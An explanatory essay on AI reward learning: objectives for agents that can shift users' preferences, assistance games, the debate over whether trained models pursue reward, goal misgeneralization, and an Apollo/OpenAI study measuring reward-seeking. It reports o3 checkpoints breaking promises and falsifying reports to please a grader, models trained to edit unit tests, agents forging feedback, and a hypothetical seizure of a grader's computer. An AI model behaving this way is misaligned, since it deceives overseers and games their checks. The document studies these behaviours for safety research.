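- $\Theta$ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to world state $s'$ and state of mind $\theta'$;
- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is how the person would judge an event from state of mind $\theta$.

A person in any state of mind can judge any event, including events that happen while they are in a different state. For example, a sober person can have a view about how a bartender should treat them when they are drunk. The definition doesn't specify which state's judgement the AI system should follow.

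#### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and showing him the theories at −100, even for times when he would want to see them. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores showing him the theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100.

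Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at first and then 100 twice, for a total of 100. Influencing Bob is therefore optimal for any run of three steps or more, although he objects to it at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the totals over three steps when Bob starts in his natural state, except for the myopic objective, which looks only one step ahead.

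| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Always influence | Do nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | 100 | 30 | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | 300 | 30 | Disregards all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | −300 | 30 | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 | 30 | Can't help him improve on that course |
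| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, with influence forbidden | Forbidden | 30 | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Bob now | −100 | 10 | Favours quick wins such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of Bob, chosen in advance | −300 or 300 | 30 or −300 | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version Bob could become | Forbidden | Permitted | Often permits only inaction |

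The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, permits a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having the agent do nothing. Among the permitted policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

Using Bob's initial judgement seems safe in this example, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories even after he loses interest. Relying on initial judgement can also push people away from their initial state of mind. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that follows his initial judgement encourages him to write poetry and keeps him at it, however miserable he becomes.

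#### Why no formula fits every case

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad the trainer nudged her and wants more nudges. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the system in the first example to influence Bob.

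An objective that depends only on the states, actions, probabilities and scores has to treat the two cases alike. It either allows the agent both to nudge Diana off the couch and to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or it allows neither. This is why the objectives tend either to reward questionable influence or to be too cautious.

A modeller could add facts that distinguish the cases, such as whether the system misled the person or whether the person agreed in advance to be pushed. This would help in cases the modeller anticipates, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could include every relevant fact for a system used as widely as a social network.

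The designer still has to choose an objective even if the MDP's state includes Bob's state of mind. An ordinary MDP can represent whichever objective the designer chooses, if necessary by including the whole history in the state. But the most natural way to write the reward is to score each step according to Bob's state of mind at that step, and this is the real-time objective that favours influencing him.

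The totals also depend on comparing scores from different versions of Bob. If natural Bob gave conspiracy content −1,000 instead of −100, influencing him would give a higher total only in runs of 13 steps or more. It isn't clear what would make either number the right one. The examples are tiny, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would in practice.

Some existing systems have similar objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a language model's answers after reading them, is close to final reward. It can favour flattery, because flattered raters may give higher ratings.

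### Keeping the reward fixed but hidden

In an assistance game, a person and an agent act together to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent never receives a reward signal, so it has none to tamper with. Instead, it has to infer the reward from the person's actions.

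Feedback is then useful to the agent as information about its reward. Suppose a wrong repair carries a penalty of either 20 or 200, with equal probability, and only the engineer knows which. Without asking, the debugging agent plans for the average penalty of 110 and waits for a lead of three, for an expected return of 3.31. If it knows the penalty, it waits for a lead of two when the penalty is 20 and four when it is 200, for an average return of 3.93. An honest answer therefore raises the agent's expected return by 0.62, and the agent will ask if asking lowers its return by less than that.

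This agent gains nothing by forging an answer of "20", because the real penalty stays the same and the forged answer gives the agent no information about it. By contrast, an agent whose received reward is calculated from whatever penalty is in the answer would earn 3.93 on average with honest answers and 5.29 with the forgery.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, this kind of agent goes straight to the user, learns that only diamonds count, and gathers them. It seeks correction, unlike an agent that merely ignores future changes to its reward function.

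Assistance games depend heavily on the agent's assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. The designer has to supply these assumptions, because the agent never sees the true reward and so can't learn them by comparing its guesses with it. Designers commonly assume that people usually pick better options and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe feedback the agent has corrupted. An agent with wrong assumptions might also dismiss a genuine correction as a mistake.

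Alternatively, the agent can maximise the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there, and the agent predicts that this would lead to a reward for diamonds. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable, because the agent's real actions can't change the result. But the agent has to predict events that never happen, and it may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made in the imagined case.

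Even an agent that wants only accurate information may get it by bad means, such as interrogating the user. Rohin Shah notes a further problem in a comment on Ward's *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (2022): an agent eventually learns as much about the reward as it can, and might then start to manipulate the person.

Assistance games also assume that there is a single hidden reward. The designer has to decide whether Bob's reward is that of natural Bob, Bob the conspiracy theorist, or some combination of them. If the agent assumes it is natural Bob's, it will treat his later requests for conspiracy theories as mistakes and refuse them. If it assumes Diana's reward is that of tired Diana, it will never nudge her, and if she exercises anyway and then asks for nudges, it will treat that request as a mistake too.

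## Testing whether a trained system behaves as a reward maximiser

Cohen and colleagues' argument applies only to agents that pursue reward. It is hard to tell from behaviour in training alone whether a system pursues reward, because a system that pursues the task itself, or follows habits that happened to score well, can behave the same way.

### What the reward does during training

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient algorithms. In the simplest version, the policy $\pi_\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, a return $G$ follows, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights $\theta$ by

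$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the step size. The update makes the action more likely in that state if the return is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a single weight, $\theta$, controls what the fault-finding agent does when one module leads by two. It repairs that module with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise tests again. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where the probability of a repair is 0.5. If the agent makes a correct repair, the return is 10 and the gradient is 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight rises by 0.5 and the probability of a repair rises to 0.62. If the repair is wrong, the weight falls by 1 and the probability falls to 0.27.

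The return appears only in the update, while the policy takes the lead as input and outputs a probability. If the designer doubled every reward and halved $\alpha$, training would produce the same weights, so no one could work out the size of the rewards from the weights alone. The agent would keep making repairs even if an engineer deleted the grader after training.

*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) separates a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which a training process uses to evaluate the agent. Once training stops, the agent only chooses actions. If an agent keeps learning, as people do, it chooses actions while training continues.

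A large network could still represent reward. If it infers what the grader probably checks and acts on that inference, a high score reinforces both the reasoning and the action. The update formula allows for policies with or without such reasoning.

### Turner's argument and the replies

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward probably won't be a trained agent's main goal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can only have one.

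Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened decisions aimed at pressing it. The robot may even avoid pressing the button, since the resulting update would make it press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

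One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training also selects for agents that approach red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced humans who want many other things. Some theorems guarantee convergence to an optimal policy, but they require the agent to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

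Critics replied that an agent that understands its situation can score higher by choosing whatever it expects the grader to reward. The debugging agent gets 9 for special-casing the visible test but averages 5.29 for honest work. Hardly any reward is perfect, so the critics expected training to gradually favour reasoning about reward. Turner answered that an agent learns only from what it tries, so one that never special-cases a test never receives the 9. This defence is weaker for current language models, which do sometimes cheat on tests.

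*2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner's follow-up, withdraws part of the 2022 argument, which assumed that early in training an agent has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now gives a higher probability than in 2022 to models pursuing reward directly, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce this behaviour spontaneously. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a model to modify its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

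A commenter on the follow-up suggests that models like OpenAI's o3 fall in between. They seem to aim to solve the task as the grader scores it, even by tampering with the testing code, but probably wouldn't short-circuit the reward itself. In a review of the 2022 essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that it isn't true by definition that agents pursue reward, but adds that they may well turn out to do so.

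The range of training tasks may affect which outcome is more likely. If an agent trains on a thousand kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets strengthened in about a thousandth of the episodes, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. *Physics of RL* (2026) shows in a mathematical toy model that reasoning about reward can dominate after training even if it is rare at the start, provided the tasks are diverse enough. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* adds that the result can depend on which strategies the agent tries first, because early successes get strengthened and then tried more often. Both results come from toy models, so they make the outcomes plausible but don't show how often either one happens.

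### The agent that ran right

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents often missed it and ran on to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right.

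Scores can easily mislead us about what an agent is pursuing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a script that picked rightward moves and jumps at random got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was looking for coins. Its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

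The agents may not have ignored the coin entirely. Di Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident, and their agents reached the real coin more often than that.

More varied training mostly fixes the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere at test time. This works because an agent that just runs right loses reward on the varied levels. It might not work on an agent that pursues reward, because such an agent scores well however varied the training is, as long as it correctly works out what the grader rewards.

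### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for reward-seeking, which means conditioning behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeker produces the same output as a model that follows the developers' intentions. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

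Telling a model in the prompt what the grader rewards is a weak test of whether it maximises reward, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the tester wants. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough either, because the model can act on beliefs about the grader without mentioning them.

Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs through further training. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a fictional world. In one world, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. One copy of the model trains on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

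Both parties have to appear in the documents because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership supported EU law, and so it used comprehensions.

Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often the model shows behaviour $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

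$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader over the other party, which is users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly over users. They attribute this mainly to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. That seems reasonable, but the method still gave an unclear answer in a case where they knew what to expect.

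#### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run. The checkpoints had no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' choice of coding style followed the grader more at the end of the run than at the start, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later checkpoints weren't just more responsive to authority in general.

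One experiment tested the model's honesty. The model needed a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but it could get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then used the tool anyway.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
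|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70 for the late checkpoint and roughly doubled them for the early one. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the late checkpoint was again much more sensitive than the early one to its beliefs about the grader.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often before it trained on the documents, so we can't conclude that they taught it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, making it keep its promise 91% of the time even though it believed that leadership wanted the task done. Both groups of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they mention honesty so often.

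The study also covers two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards by editing unit tests. In short Python tasks that involved choosing between comprehensions and loops, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the reward-hacking version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so Højmark and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

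#### How far the result reaches

The o3 results come from one training run of one model family, without the safety training that developers normally add before release. They don't show how often the released o3, or any other product, breaks promises. Reward-seeking also depends on context. Most of the tests were short programming tasks, and a model that reasons about graders when coding may not do so in conversation.

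Training on the documents might change more than the intended beliefs, and a model may fail to recall a belief when it matters. A small difference could therefore mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents didn't work. Højmark and colleagues also warn that future models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their real preferences.

The results don't settle the dispute with Turner. The late checkpoint completed the task when it broke its promise, so it never had to choose between reward and the task. The test also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

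Reward-seeking is also a weaker property than reward maximisation. If the debugging agent believes that the penalty for a wrong repair has risen to 200, any reward-seeker should become more careful, but a maximiser has to wait for a lead of exactly four. Højmark and colleagues measured which party the models sided with, but did not test whether they calculated the best response.

### Does a capable agent need a model of its world?

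The agent–environment model also assumes that the agent predicts what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this must be true, in a limited sense, of any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

Their agent receives a goal along with the history so far, and picks an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the depth. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. The theorem says that the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

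$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and inferring the probabilities from its choices. For example, suppose an action works 80% of the time, and an experimenter asks the agent to achieve either "at most $k$ successes in 100 tries" or "more than $k$". A good agent pursues the second option when $k$ is small and switches to the first when $k$ reaches about 80, so the switching point reveals the action's success rate.

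With $P = 0.8$ and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.19 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. For rare events, the bound is much larger relative to $P$. If $P$ is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times $P$. An agent that is good at long tasks can therefore still know little about unlikely accidents.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from every state to every other. The last condition, called "communicating", rules out permanent mistakes. The agent must also see the state and have at least two actions. The fault-finding example breaks two of these conditions, because the fault is hidden and nothing can undo the end of the episode.

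The range of goals matters as much as the environment. The fault-finding agent's best policy is to wait for a lead of two whether the test is right 75%, 80% or 85% of the time, so following that policy doesn't show that the agent knows the test's accuracy. Similarly, Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent, which pursues only goals it can achieve in the next step, can be optimal even though its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

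The experiments used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. A version of the extraction method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer sequences of goals.

The theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information for someone else to reconstruct a world model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan. Richens and colleagues also leave open what an agent must learn about the hidden states that a belief state describes.

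### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Interpretability researchers look for this information in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They often train a probe, a simple model that predicts some fact from the activations. Richens and colleagues cite 2022 work by Li and colleagues, who used probes to recover the state of a game board. A probe may find information that the network doesn't use, or compute part of the answer itself, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the network acts as if the board had changed.

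Shai, Marzen and colleagues applied the idea to belief states in 2024. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, only to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by a process with hidden states. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief about the hidden state after each sequence, which they compared with the transformers' activations. A linear map from the activations closely reproduced the correct beliefs, including their intricate fractal pattern.

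In a 2025 follow-up, Piotrowski and colleagues examined how a transformer computes such beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one observation at a time, but a transformer's attention layers combine information from earlier positions in parallel. They found that the first layer performs a constrained, approximate version of the update, which later layers refine.

This is good evidence that networks can learn something like a belief state without anyone programming it in. But the networks were small, were trained on artificial processes with few hidden states, and made predictions instead of choosing actions. A large agent could track beliefs about some parts of its task and use crude rules for others.

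An engineer can first test the debugging agent's behaviour. The histories "B" and "A, B, B" give the same belief, so an agent that relies on its belief should act the same way after both, unlike the simple system that looks for two matching reports in a row. If the agent passes this test, the engineer can look for the lead in its activations, change it from "level" to "A ahead by two", and see whether the agent repairs A.

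### Judging arguments from reward to behaviour

People often argue that a system will do X because it is trained on reward. This argument is sound only if there is evidence for one of two ways the reward could lead to X.

- Training rewarded X, or something the system doesn't distinguish from X, often enough to make it a habit, and the new situation is similar enough to trigger that habit.
- The system acts on its beliefs about the grader in this kind of situation, believes that the grader rewards X more than the alternatives, and is able to do X.

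Training records can support the first route, but researchers must also vary the situation, as Di Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues' method can provide evidence that a system acts on its beliefs about the grader, provided the test tasks resemble the situation in question.

Suppose someone predicts that a debugging agent will special-case visible tests. If it often received high scores for this in training, the first route is enough to support the prediction, whether or not the agent has any concept of reward. A prediction that the same agent will take over the computer that runs its grader, when it has never done anything similar, depends on the second route. Evidence that the agent adjusts its coding style to please graders would make this prediction more plausible, but wouldn't show that it would take control of the grader rather than finish its work.

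Reassuring predictions, such as "We rewarded honesty, so it will be honest", also need one of the two routes. If the evidence supports only the second route, the prediction depends on the system continuing to believe that a grader is checking for honesty. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed this and 13% of the time when it believed the opposite.
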